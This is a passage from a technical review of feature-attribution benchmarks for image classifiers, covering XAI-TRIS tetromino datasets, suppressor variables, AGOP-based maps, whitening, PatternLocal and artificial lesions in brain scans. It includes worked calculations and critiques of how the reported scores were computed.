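The four model-ignorant baselines are the Sobel filter, the Laplace filter, uniform random numbers and the input image. Both filters detect edges. The Sobel filter responds to horizontal and vertical differences between neighbouring pixels, and the Laplace filter responds where the brightness gradient changes sharply.

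### How visible the shapes are

To choose α, XAI-TRIS trained ten models at each of 20 values and looked for one at which average test accuracy reached at least 80 per cent, because a map can only reveal the pattern if the model has learned it. However, this criterion made some shapes far easier to see than others.

The rescaling makes it possible to calculate how far a shape stands out. A LIN shape covers a sixteenth of the image. For its squared pixel values to have the same total as the background's, its pixels must be √16 = 4 times as large as the background's standard deviation. After weighting with α = 0.03, the height of the shape is

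4 · 0.03/0.97 = 0.12

standard deviations, ignoring the blur. A RIGID shape covers a 64th of the image and has α = 0.575 on white noise, so its height is 8 · 0.575/0.425 = 10.8. The table gives the same calculation for all additive problems, together with the average test accuracy of the two networks.

| Problem | Background | α | Height of the shape | Accuracy, fully connected (%) | Accuracy, convolutional (%) |
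|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | white | 0.03 | 0.12 | 87.9 | 90.1 |
| LIN | smoothed | 0.02 | 0.08 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| LIN | photographs | 0.1 | 0.44 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| MULT | white | 0.64 | – | 85.8 | 100.0 |
| MULT | smoothed | 0.04 | – | 89.2 | 98.5 |
| MULT | photographs | 0.3 | – | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| RIGID | white | 0.575 | 10.8 | 88.9 | 100.0 |
| RIGID | smoothed | 0.375 | 4.8 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
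| RIGID | photographs | 0.6 | 12 | 92.0 | 99.9 |
| XOR | white | 0.1 | 0.31 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| XOR | smoothed | 0.1 | 0.31 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| XOR | photographs | 0.2 | 0.71 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

On white noise, the moving shapes are almost 90 times as strong relative to the background as the LIN shapes. A LIN pixel is nearly all noise, so the model has to average over hundreds of pixels, while a RIGID shape is obvious at a glance. Any difference between the LIN and RIGID scores could come from the movement, the visibility of the shapes, or the size of the mask.

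Clark and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise caution with the RIGID results, since objects in realistic images usually stand out much less. They also mention using the same α for every problem. This would equalise the signal weight, but the networks would not learn RIGID at the low values used for LIN, and LIN would be trivial at the high values used for RIGID. With either choice, the problems differ in more than one way, which complicates comparisons between them. Comparisons between methods on the same dataset and network are not affected.

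Both networks also share one α, which has to be high enough for the weaker one. On RIGID with white noise, the fully connected network reached 88.9 per cent accuracy, while the convolutional network reached 100 per cent. The convolutional network's maps therefore come from an easier task than that network needed to be accurate.

### Results across the sixteen methods

No method scored best on every problem. For a given dataset and network, most methods got similar scores. The gradient-based methods resembled each other especially closely, as did the versions of SHAP. Deep SHAP is adapted to deep networks, but it was not consistently better than Gradient SHAP on the convolutional network, which may have been too shallow to show a benefit.

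The shapes were recognisable in many of the maps, even where the signal was weak. But importance mass accuracy was often 0.5 or less, so at least half of the attribution fell outside the mask. In the main comparison, only four averages exceeded 0.8, all for the convolutional network on RIGID: LRP on white noise and on photographs, and Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients on white noise.

LIME failed on every dataset. It did better on a smaller version of the benchmark with 8×8 images, which suggests that the number of pixels was the problem. Permutation importance had high importance mass accuracy on many problems with the convolutional network, but low accuracy by the same measure with the fully connected one. Most methods had higher precision than the model-ignorant baselines on most combinations of problem and network, a more favourable result than on the other two scores.

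Smoothing the background lowered most scores and made them more variable. The maps of the linear and fully connected models often had halos of attribution on pixels just outside the shape. The useful suppressor variables are located there, so the halos fit the theory.

Importance mass accuracy dropped most on RIGID, but suppressor variables may not explain the whole drop. The smoothed version also had a lower α than the white one, which made its shapes less than half as strong. XOR allows a cleaner comparison because, on both backgrounds, α was 0.1 and the networks were almost perfectly accurate.

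### Why pattern methods do well on fixed shapes

PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on LIN, as they had on the earlier linear benchmark with suppressor variables. PatternAttribution had the highest importance mass accuracy of all methods on LIN with white noise, for both the linear model and the fully connected network. The two methods were also the best on XOR, where PatternAttribution again led on white noise. Because of the training failures, the XOR result applies only to the fully connected network. Both did worse on RIGID.

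The XOR result is weaker evidence than it seems because a method can score well without responding to the individual image, as on the earlier linear benchmark. Every XOR image contains both shapes in the same places, and Clark and colleagues point out that pattern methods tend to learn the complete signal, including the shapes of both classes.

Methods that follow the model more closely may have a disadvantage on XOR, even if the model is ideal. Let t measure how well an image matches the T, with a positive value for a bright T and a negative value for a dark one, and let l do the same for the L. With white noise and suitable scaling, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of class 0 and class 1 is

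f = log cosh(t + l) − log cosh(t − l).

When t and l are both large, this is close to 2·min(|t|, |l|), positive if t and l have the same sign and negative otherwise. The magnitude of the output depends almost entirely on the shape with the weaker match, because the decision is only as certain as the less certain of the two signs.

At α = 0.1, t and l are around 25 in magnitude, with a standard deviation of 5. If t = 28 and l = 22, the output is 44, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline attributes 41 to the pixels of the L and 3 to those of the T. The importance mass accuracy is still 1, since no attribution falls on the background, but the earth mover's score is poor because nearly all the attribution is on one shape. In a trained network with slightly noisy gradients, background pixels could also outrank the pixels of the T, which would lower precision.

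This calculation can't explain why PatternAttribution led on importance mass accuracy, which doesn't penalise omissions. It must have led there because less of its attribution falls on the background. That is plausible because it estimates its patterns from the whole training set, which averages out the noise of individual images.

### Which network has the better maps

On LIN, the choice of network made little difference to most scores. The convolutional network produced better maps on RIGID, while the fully connected network did relatively better on MULT and XOR. Both networks were at least 99.9 per cent accurate on XOR, yet their maps differed in quality, so anyone choosing between them by accuracy would miss this difference.

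Higher accuracy didn't guarantee better maps either. On MULT with white noise, the convolutional network classified every test image correctly, and the fully connected one only 85.8 per cent. The fully connected network's advantage on fixed shapes probably comes from having a separate weight for each pixel, which lets it learn to ignore a background position completely. A convolutional filter responds to the background and the shape alike, and later layers have to remove the unwanted responses.

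The convolutional filter treats all positions alike, which helps when shapes move. The shapes' visibility also contributes to the high scores, because LRP, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP all tend to give larger attributions to features with large values. Copying the pixel values of a RIGID image on white noise would alone put about a fifth of the map's total inside the mask. The averages above 0.8 are much higher, so the maps must also reflect information from the network about the shape's position.

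### The edge filter

On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all attribution methods on both RIGID and XOR. On RIGID, it had the highest importance mass accuracy of any map for the fully connected network and nearly the highest for the convolutional one.

This happened because of how the datasets were generated. A common version of the filter adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. If the background has a standard deviation of 1, the filter's response has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, on white noise and about 0.014 on smoothed noise, where neighbouring pixels are nearly equal.

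At the edge of a shape, the response is roughly a tenth of the shape's height. On smoothed backgrounds, this is about 0.01 for LIN, 0.04 for XOR and at least 0.5 for RIGID. The background response is 0.014, so the edges in LIN are too weak to distinguish from it, while those in XOR stand out and those in RIGID dominate the map. This is consistent with the filter doing so well on XOR and RIGID.

The edge filter scored best even though it marks only outlines, which the earth mover's score penalises more than marking part of a shape. Its lead is a reason not to use an attribution map to locate a shape on a smooth background. But, as with other low scores on correlated noise, it doesn't show that the attribution methods misdescribe the networks. Photographs contain many edges of their own, so LRP's average above 0.8 for the convolutional network on that background is harder to match with an edge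 filter, even though the RIGID shapes there were the most visible in the benchmark.

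## The same four problems on 8×8 images, and how scoring changes the ranking

Clark and colleagues first designed XAI-TRIS with 8×8-pixel images and enlarged them later. In the small version, each shape covers four pixels with unblurred edges, and each dataset has 10,000 images. In May 2026, Katakam used these images to compare integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient with maps built from training-set gradients. Katakam concluded that integrated gradients work best on moving shapes, that a static map works best on multiplied ones, and that every method fails on XOR. Much of the ranking depends on which pixels counted as correct.

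The classifier is a convolutional network with 234 parameters. Clark and colleagues' network for small images has the same number if its last pooling layer leaves one value per filter. In that case, the first layer has 20 parameters, the next three have 68 each, and the output layer has 10 and receives only four values. The pooling also skips positions, unlike in the network for 64×64 images. On white noise, Katakam's networks were 80 to 94 per cent accurate.

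### Maps built from training-set gradients

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the matrix

M = (1/n) · Σₛ gₛgₛᵀ,

where gₛ is the gradient of the predicted class's score for training image s. Its diagonal entry Mⱼⱼ is the mean squared gradient of pixel j. Katakam took up this matrix because earlier work had linked it to the weights that networks learn, and derived three maps from it:

- AGOP-Local, |gⱼ|, is the plain gradient without its sign.
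- AGOP-Weighted, |gⱼ| · √(Mⱼⱼ / maxₖ Mₖₖ), reduces the gradient at pixels that rarely matter in the training set.
- AGOP-Global, Mⱼⱼ, is the static map from the hand calculations. Software can collect it during training, so it costs nothing to look up later.

All three ignore the off-diagonal entries, which record whether the output responds to two features in the same direction. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) illustrates why direction matters with f(x) = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1). With a zero baseline, integrated gradients are (1, 1), but moving the input in the direction (1, 1) leaves the output unchanged. The diagonal of M is also (1, 1). Only the off-diagonal entry, −1, shows that the output responds to the two features in opposite directions.

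### The reported scores

The pointing game score is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the ground-truth mask. Energy is another name for relevance mass accuracy, the share of attribution inside the mask. Intersection over union keeps only the pixels above a threshold, then divides the number of kept pixels inside the mask by the number of pixels that are kept, in the mask, or both. If six pixels exceed the threshold and three of them lie inside a four-pixel mask, the score is 3/(6 + 4 − 3) = 0.43.

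The table lists the pointing score and the mean intersection over union (IoU) on white noise.

| Method | Linear: pointing | Linear: IoU | Multiplied: pointing | Multiplied: IoU | Moving: pointing | Moving: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.093 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| Gradient | 0.667 | 0.201 | 0.304 | 0.090 | 0.774 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.579 | 0.181 | 0.446 | 0.165 | 0.764 | 0.242 |
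| Integrated gradients | 0.697 | 0.218 | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.973 | 0.540 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.642 | 0.314 | 0.377 | 0.204 | 0.767 | 0.233 |
| AGOP-Global (static) | 0.491 | 0.235 | 0.506 | 0.337 | 0.098 | 0.080 |

Integrated gradients score far higher than the other methods on moving shapes but worse than random on multiplied ones. The static map does well on multiplied shapes but poorly on moving ones. On the linear problem, integrated gradients have the best pointing score, but AGOP-Weighted has the best IoU.

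Grad-CAM's pointing score of exactly zero is worse than chance, so coarseness alone can't explain it. Enlarging a 3×3 feature map produces peaks at only about nine places in the image. If none of them falls on the fixed shapes, Grad-CAM misses every time. Moving shapes sometimes cover one of these places, which fits Grad-CAM's score of 0.140 on them.

Katakam also ran two removal tests, both scored by the model's average confidence. Deletion removes pixels, so a lower score is better, while insertion adds them back in the same order, so a higher score is better. On the linear problem, Grad-CAM scored best on both tests (0.442 for deletion and 0.638 for insertion), even though it never pointed at the shape.

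The IoU scores are consistent with a threshold at half of the map's highest value. That threshold keeps about 32 of the 64 pixels in a map of uniform random numbers, which gives an expected IoU of 0.060 with a four-pixel mask. Always keeping 32 pixels would fit the random scores equally well, but it would limit every map's IoU to at most 4/32 = 0.125.

With this kind of threshold, the score depends on how sharply a map is peaked as well as on how it ranks the pixels. For example, gradient values of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 are all above half of the maximum, but squaring them gives 1, 0.64 and 0.36, and the last value falls below the threshold. For an exactly linear model, AGOP-Weighted is proportional to the squared gradient, so it ranks the pixels as the gradient does but can have a different IoU. Some of its 44 per cent lead over integrated gradients on the linear problem may come from this sharpening.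 *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) makes the related point that the concentration of a map can influence its score, depending on the metric and on how the benchmark represents the ground truth.

### Which pixels counted as correct

On the linear problem, random maps have an energy of 0.062, or about 4/64, so the mask must contain only the four pixels of the shape present in the image. Clark and colleagues' mask also includes the position of the absent shape, so random maps would score 8/64 = 0.125 against it.

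The static map's pointing scores support this reading. Its highest pixel is the same in every image. If that pixel belongs to the T, it hits in every T image and misses in every L image. With balanced classes the score should be 0.5, and the reported values are 0.491 and 0.506.

The calculation also works for moving shapes. A T or L in any given rotation fits into an 8×8 image in 42 places and covers a given pixel near the centre in four of them. A fixed central pixel should therefore score 4/42 = 0.095, which is close to the static map's score of 0.098.

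On the fixed problems, a mask with only the present shape penalises static maps. Half of the images count the attribution at one position and half count it at the other, so a static map's average energy is exactly half its energy on both shapes and can't exceed 0.5. Doubling the reported 0.308 and 0.331 shows that the static map has 62 per cent of its energy on the two shapes in the linear problem and 66 per cent in the multiplied one, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random map. This conversion doesn't work for maps that change with the image.

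### Why integrated gradients did badly on multiplied shapes

For an ideal model of multiplied patterns on white noise, integrated gradients highlight only the two shape positions. Katakam's result, an energy of 0.062, seems to contradict this. Katakam attributes it to a noisy gradient landscape along the path from the baseline. A simpler explanation is that the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, and the shape that is present has dim pixels.

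This can be checked against the other problems. For the linear problem, Katakam used a signal weight of α = 0.18, the value Clark and colleagues chose for small images. If Katakam also used their weights for the other problems (0.70 for multiplied shapes and 0.65 for moving ones), and if α = 0.70 shrinks a pixel to 0.3 times its original value, we can calculate the average brightness of a shape pixel, ignoring its sign, from the generator. Multiplying the gradient's measured energy by this brightness gives a prediction for integrated gradients.

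| Problem | Brightness of shape pixels relative to the rest | Energy of the gradient | Predicted energy of integrated gradients | Measured energy of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.36 | 0.300 | 0.37 | 0.365 |
| Multiplied | 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.06 | 0.062 |
| Moving | 9.3 | 0.348 | 0.83 | 0.784 |

In the linear row, for example, the prediction is 0.3 · 1.36/(0.3 · 1.36 + 0.7) = 0.37. The calculation assumes that the gradient at the input is typical of the whole path. This is only roughly true, but the calculation reproduces both the success on moving shapes and the failure on multiplied ones.

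The moving shapes are bright enough to locate without an attribution method. At α = 0.65, a shape pixel is about 7.4 standard deviations above the background. Using the image itself as the attribution map would give a pointing score and an IoU close to 1, compared with 0.973 and 0.540 for integrated gradients. Katakam's only baseline that didn't use the model was random numbers, so the comparison doesn't show this.

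On multiplied shapes, the methods would rank in the same order under this mask even with a perfect classifier. If the shape multiplies the noise by 0.3, the mask should contain 50 per cent of the energy of the ideal model's static map, about 24 per cent for its gradient map and about 12 per cent for its integrated gradients. Katakam measured 33, 17 and 6 per cent. The IoU of the ideal model's integrated gradients would be about 0.02, well below random, because the dim pixels rarely reach half of the map's maximum. If the mask included both shapes, it would contain 100 per cent of the energy of all three maps.

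The low score is therefore weak evidence that the network computes something other than the weighted sum of squares. Accuracy is better evidence, because the ideal classifier would be right 98 per cent of the time under these assumptions, whereas Clark and colleagues' convolutional network reached 83.1 per cent. The static map also places a third of its total outside both shapes. Max pooling may contribute, since it keeps only the largest response in each small window, and a bright background pixel can easily produce a larger response than a dim shape pixel beside it. Scoring the maps again with both shapes in the mask would separate the network's errors from the effect of the mask, but Katakam did not report such scores.

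### The XOR scores

Katakam reports that no method had an IoU above 0.01 on XOR and concludes that the problem requires second-order methods. However, several of the scores are negative, including −0.142 for integrated gradients. IoU cannot be negative with a mask of zeros and ones, because neither the intersection nor the union can be negative.

A mask that keeps the signs of the shapes would explain the numbers. Suppose that it contains +1 on the pixels of a bright shape, −1 on those of a dark one, and 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that the software computes the intersection by multiplying the kept pixels by the mask and adding up the results, and the union as

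kept pixels + sum of the mask − intersection.

The next table applies this to a random map that keeps 32 pixels, on average four of them on the shapes, and to a perfect map that keeps exactly the eight shape pixels.

| T and L | Share of images | Random map | Perfect map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bright | ¼ | 4/36 = 0.111 | 8/8 = 1 |
| Both dark | ¼ | −4/28 = −0.143 | −8/8 = −1 |
| One bright, one dark | ½ | 0 | 0 |
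| Average | | −0.008 | 0 |

The random maps' reported IoU is −0.008. Their energy should average zero, and the reported value is 0.001. The static map's reported pointing score of 0.497 also fits a signed mask, because a fixed pixel on a shape is then a hit whenever that shape is bright, which is half of the time. With an ordinary mask of both shapes, the pixel would be a hit in every image or in none, so the score could only be 1 or 0.

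Katakam may have used each image's stored pattern directly as the mask, which would explain the masks in all four problems. Clark and colleagues describe the stored masks as the tetromino patterns that form the ground truth. In the linear and multiplied problems, each image contains only one pattern, and in XOR the patterns have values of +1 and −1. It is unclear from the published description whether the stored masks keep these signs, so this explanation is an inference from the scores. Checking the code that generates the masks, or the data files, would settle it.

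If the inference is right, the IoU and energy scores can't show that the methods fail on XOR, because a perfect map would also average zero. Some of the scores suggest that the methods don't fail. Under a signed mask, energy is the share of attribution on bright shapes minus the share on dark ones. Integrated gradients have an energy of −0.158, so at least 15.8 per cent of their attribution must fall on the shapes, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random map. The static map scores some hits, so its highest pixel must lie on a shape.

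The removal tests, which don't use a mask, also contradict the conclusion. On XOR, integrated gradients had a deletion score of 0.459, compared with 0.550 for random maps. The difference was almost the same on the linear problem, where the scores were 0.463 and 0.560. The static map had the best deletion and insertion scores of all methods on XOR. Removal tests have their own weaknesses, but these results would be hard to explain if the maps contained no information about the features the network uses.

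Another experiment in *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) shows that first-order methods can find features that interact. Katakam generated tables with 20 features and three classes. The class scores were x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄, so 14 features were noise. A map that treated all features alike would give 70 per cent of its total to noise. Integrated gradients gave 53 per cent, SHAP 50 and LIME 63. A new method, which multiplies the gradient by most of the full matrix M before multiplying it by the input, reduced the share to 40 per cent.

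These results are only moderately good, but the attribution methods may not be responsible for all of the noise. The network classified every training sample correctly even though the generator had added random errors to the class scores, and its test accuracy was only 84 per cent. It had probably memorised some of the errors using the noise features. A correct attribution map would therefore assign some importance to those features.

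### Rendered scenes and smoothed backgrounds

Katakam repeated the image comparison on CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of rendered scenes with metal and rubber objects. Katakam selected 4,952 scenes in which one material dominates and trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to identify that material, whereas the original task concerns one object in each scene. The classifier was correct on 91.5 per cent of the validation images. The mask contained all objects, which cover about 16.2 per cent of the pixels.

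The 8×8 results are not good evidence that the static map finds the objects. Its IoU was 0.149, compared with 0.129 for AGOP-Weighted and 0.109 for integrated gradients, which Katakam takes as confirmation that the findings generalise. But random maps scored 0.130, and a map that marked the entire image would score about 0.162. SmoothGrad had the highest score, 0.179. The static map, integrated gradients and random maps all had a deletion score of 0.479. The static map's pointing score was zero across 500 images, so its highest pixel must lie where objects almost never appear.

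The smoothed backgrounds of XAI-TRIS should have shown how suppressor variables affect the maps, but Katakam's networks were about 50 per cent accurate on them, which is chance level, and all methods scored close to random. Katakam describes these backgrounds as spurious and class-specific, but in Clark and colleagues' generator they are smoothed noise unrelated to the class. A background that differed between the classes would make the task easier.

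Networks can learn these problems. Clark and colleagues' small convolutional network was 86.4 to 99.5 per cent accurate on smoothed backgrounds, depending on the problem. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) required at least 80 per cent accuracy from every model trained on these images. Both groups trained for 500 passes through the data and Katakam for 100, which may explain the difference in accuracy. A network that performs at chance has not learned to cancel the background, so Katakam's results don't show how any of these maps treat suppressor variables.

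## Two ways to reduce attributions to noise: whitening and PatternLocal

On smoothed backgrounds, a good classifier uses pixels outside the shape to cancel noise, and most attribution methods mark those pixels as important. A user who wants the attribution map to show only the signal can whiten the data before training or correct the map afterwards with PatternLocal, a recent method.

### How whitening works

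Whitening replaces the features x with new features z = Wx, where the matrix W makes the new features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, this requires

WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

Infinitely many matrices meet this condition, because rotating uncorrelated features of equal variance leaves them uncorrelated. The choice matters for attribution because a user can draw the score of the 17th new feature on the image only if that feature still corresponds to the 17th pixel.

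*Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) compares five common whitening methods. PCA whitening produces mixtures of all the features, ordered by how much of the total variation they capture, so the new features no longer correspond to individual original ones. Sphering uses W = Σ^(−1/2), which keeps z as close to x as possible in average squared distance. A variant that starts from the correlation matrix maximises the average correlation between each new feature and its original. On a standard dataset of four flower measurements, the variant gave correlations between 0.68 and 0.96, while two of the four correlations for PCA whitening were 0.01 and 0.15.

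Cholesky whitening processes the features in a fixed order, and the result depends on that order. It only rescales the first feature, removes from the second whatever the first predicts, and so on. Partial regression replaces each feature with the part that the other features together can't predict. These remaining parts can still be correlated with each other, so partial regression isn't strictly a whitening method.

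The earlier example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d shows what the transforms do to a suppressor variable. Let s have variance 1 and d variance 9. Sphering then gives

z₁ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂, z₂ = −0.6x₁ + 0.87x₂.

The table lists the new features, the weights that let a linear model recover s exactly, and the resulting input-times-gradient map for s = 1 and d = 3.

| Transform | First feature | Second feature | Weights | Map |
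|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | s + d | d | (1, −1) | (4, −3) |
| Sphering | 0.8s + 0.2d | −0.6s + 0.27d | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.12, −0.12) |
| Cholesky, x₁ first | 0.32s + 0.32d | −0.95s + 0.11d | (0.32, −0.95) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Cholesky, x₂ first | s | 0.33d | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Partial regression | s | −0.9s + 0.1d | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Sphering raises the first feature's share of the map from 57 to 90 per cent. The model still has a second feature, but sphering replaces the original x₂, which was unrelated to s, with a feature that contains s. A score for this new feature is no longer a false positive in the statistical sense, although it still appears at the position of x₂ on the image.

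Whitening also leaves the best solution unchanged. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whitened model with respect to the original x₁ and x₂ is still (1, −1). The map improves only because its scores are for the whitened features rather than for x₁ and x₂.

### The two-variable result in general

In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark and colleagues derived the optimal classifier's weights for the general two-variable problem, in which the noise in x₂ is only correlated with the noise in x₁. Whenever the noise is correlated, x₂ still has a non-zero weight after sphering, either of its two close relatives, or Cholesky whitening with x₁ first. Only partial regression gives it a weight of zero.

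Sphering does shrink the weight. Without a transform, the ratio of the second weight to the first is −Σ₁₂/Σ₂₂. After sphering it is

−Σ₁₂/(Σ₂₂ + √det Σ),

which is always smaller in magnitude. In the earlier example where the suppressor had 2.07 times the weight of the informative feature, the ratio falls to 0.51, so the suppressor no longer ranks first.

Partial regression succeeds because the part of x₁ that x₂ can't predict is, up to scale, exactly what the optimal classifier computes. For linear problems, this result extends to any number of features, although Clark and colleagues say that it fails with more than two. If Σ is invertible, the residual of feature j (the part that the other features can't predict) is proportional to the jth entry of Σ⁻¹x. The optimal classifier computes δᵀΣ⁻¹x, where δ is the difference between the class means, so it needs only the residuals of features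 whose means differ between the classes.

A real network may still not benefit. On a smooth background, neighbouring pixels predict each other almost perfectly, so very little remains once the predictable part is removed, and small errors in estimating Σ matter a great deal. The argument also doesn't extend to XOR or multiplied patterns, where the class means don't differ.

### Whitening the tetromino images

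Clark and colleagues used the 8×8 images of XAI-TRIS with smoothed backgrounds. After each of five transforms, they trained new linear, fully connected and convolutional classifiers and ran sixteen attribution methods. They scored the methods on precision and the earth mover's score, and used the same problems with white noise to measure performance without correlated backgrounds.

Sphering, symmetric orthogonalization, and optimal signal preservation (the correlation-based variant of sphering) brought both scores nearly up to the white-noise level, averaged over methods and problems. Cholesky whitening and partial regression sometimes improved on the untransformed images, but by less. The Cholesky version processed the pixels row by row from the top left, which is one of an enormous number of possible orders. As the table shows, the order can determine whether a map is perfect or poor.

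The three leading transforms are almost the same method, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Each takes the inverse square root of a matrix: the covariance matrix for sphering, the correlation matrix for optimal signal preservation, and the matrix of average products for symmetric orthogonalization. The data here had a mean of zero, which makes the matrix of average products equal to the covariance matrix.

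The gains varied across attribution methods and models. Clark and colleagues compared all sixteen methods with and without symmetric orthogonalization and found a slight overall increase, with the methods' ranking roughly unchanged. They point out that every transform uses only linear relationships between pixels, but three of the four problems are non-linear.

Part of the gain may come from making the tetrominoes brighter relative to the background, rather than from changing how the classifier treats suppressor variables. Sphering a smooth background works much like sharpening a photograph, since it shrinks the slow variation that neighbouring pixels share and amplifies abrupt changes. This brightens the sharp-edged tetrominoes, and several attribution methods favour bright pixels. *Feature salience* (2026) makes this explanation more plausible, because it found that attribution maps for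 photographs of dogs and cats highlighted a watermark even when the model had never seen watermarks during training. A demanding minimum standard for whitening would therefore be that the resulting attribution maps outperform the whitened image itself, used as a map.

Whitening also can't help explain a model that is already in use, because it requires training a new model on the whitened data, and the attribution maps describe that new model.

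### The steps of PatternLocal

PatternLocal does not change the model, and it works with any model that has a useful local linear approximation. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) proposed it in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* as an extension of activation patterns, which recover the signal from a linear model's weights. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extended activation patterns to models that add up a separate curve for each feature.

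To explain the prediction for an input x*, the method takes these steps:

1. Fit a linear surrogate to the model around x*, for example with LIME. Call its weights w.
2. Compute the surrogate's output, ỹ = wᵀx, for the training samples.
3. Give each training sample a weight that decreases with its distance from x*. The function that sets these weights is called the kernel.
4. Regress every feature on ỹ, using those weights.

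With a squared penalty of strength λ, the result is

a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where the covariance and variance use the kernel's weights. If all training samples count equally, a is proportional to Cov(x)·w, the formula for the activation pattern, with the local weights in place of the weights of a linear model. The regression uses the surrogate's output instead of the true label because the label would describe the task and not the model.

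This change also lets the method work on XOR, where an ordinary activation pattern is zero. Each signal covaries with the local linear approximation, whose weights vary by input.

### A suppressor variable in an XOR problem

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three features,

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d,

and the class sign(s₁s₂). The signals s₁ and s₂ are independent with variance 1, and d is noise. The third feature is a suppressor variable. The product

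f(x) = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

cancels the noise and always has the correct sign. Its gradient is

w = (x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃) = (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂).

These weights always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0 because raising d by 1 changes the input by (1, −1, 1) and leaves the output unchanged, which means the gradient has no component in that direction. The suppressor's weight is zero only if s₁ = s₂. In half of all samples, the signals have opposite signs, so s₁ − s₂ is larger in magnitude than either signal and the suppressor ranks first.

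For example, s₁ = 2, s₂ = −1 and d = 1 give the input (3, −2, 1) and the gradient (−1, 2, 3). Half of the gradient's total magnitude is on x₃.

Now multiply by the covariance matrix. If d has variance v, the covariances of x₃ with the three features are v, −v and v, so its covariance with the surrogate's output is

v·w₁ − v·w₂ + v·w₃ = v·(w₁ − w₂ + w₃) = 0.

The same identity reduces the first two entries to w₁ and w₂. The map is therefore proportional to (−1, 2, 0), so the suppressor no longer receives any attribution.

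This derivation uses the covariance of the whole dataset, although the method's formula uses the covariance near x*. The two agree only if the kernel is so wide that it weights near and far points almost equally. For normally distributed data and a Gaussian kernel, we can calculate the local covariance exactly. The table gives the share of attribution on x₃ in the example above, with v = 1.

| Width (standard deviation) of the kernel | Share on x₃ |
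|---|---|
| Extremely wide | 0% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 1 | 33% |
| Extremely narrow | 50% |

With a very narrow kernel, PatternLocal returns the original gradient, because the kernel's round shape determines the covariance within a small enough neighbourhood and the correlations that reveal the noise vanish. Identifying a suppressor variable therefore requires a kernel wide enough to include points far from the input, and most of the map's locality comes from the surrogate. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal gave x₃ almost no attribution, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and the gradient all gave it a substantial score.

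### Results on LIN, XOR and RIGID

The main comparison used 64×64 XAI-TRIS images, white-noise and smoothed backgrounds, and fully connected networks with more than 90 per cent test accuracy. It covered a range of signal weights α but left out multiplied patterns and photographic backgrounds. PatternLocal clearly led on XOR, and on RIGID with white noise. On LIN, its example maps matched the shapes well, but Gjølbye and colleagues name only XOR and RIGID as cases where it beat all other methods. On RIGID with smoothed backgrounds, PatternLocal did much better than the other attribution methods, but the Sobel and Laplace edge filters matched or beat it.

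The best evidence that PatternLocal removes suppressor variables comes from a version of XOR in which the background changes gradually from white to smoothed noise while α stays at 0.2. PatternLocal's scores remained stable as the share of smoothed noise grew, while every other method got worse.

However, PatternLocal also led on XOR with white noise, where there are no suppressor variables to remove. The covariance matrix may explain why. All 256 pixels of the T brighten and darken together from image to image, so the matrix captures the whole shape, and the same is true of the L. At α = 0.2, a shape's amplitude is about 0.71 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the covariance between two of its pixels is 0.71² ≈ 0.5 times the noise variance. With a very wide kernel, multiplying by the matrix adds half the sum of the shape's weights to each of its pixels. This makes their average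 score 1 + 256/2 = 129 times as large, while background pixels keep their original scores.

Even if the surrogate's weights were independent random numbers with mean zero, the same step would move about half of the total attribution onto the two shapes, which cover only an eighth of the image before blurring. PatternNet and PatternAttribution have a similar advantage when shapes stay in place. The comparison had no control with random surrogate weights. Such a control would show how much of the lead on XOR depends on the model.

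### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Tetrominoes have straight edges and stand on simple backgrounds. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, built a more realistic test from brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults. They added three to five artificial lesions to each slice, at random positions within the brain. All lesions in a slice belong to one of two types, which define the classes. The types differ in compactness,

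4π · area / perimeter²,

which is 1 for a circle and 0.79 for a square. Regular lesions score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. Oliveira and colleagues chose two types of lesion instead of healthy and diseased brains because it is hard to say which pixels a correct map of a healthy brain should mark.

The ground-truth mask contains all lesion pixels. Brain tissue outside the lesions can act as a suppressor variable, since it helps a model estimate the tissue that a lesion covers. A model may not need every pixel in the mask, because the outline alone can separate round lesions from ragged ones.

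In the original experiments, nearly all the networks were more than 90 per cent accurate, but the precision of their maps varied from very good to very poor across slices. Among equally accurate networks, those pretrained to classify brain scans by sex produced better maps than those pretrained to classify photographs.

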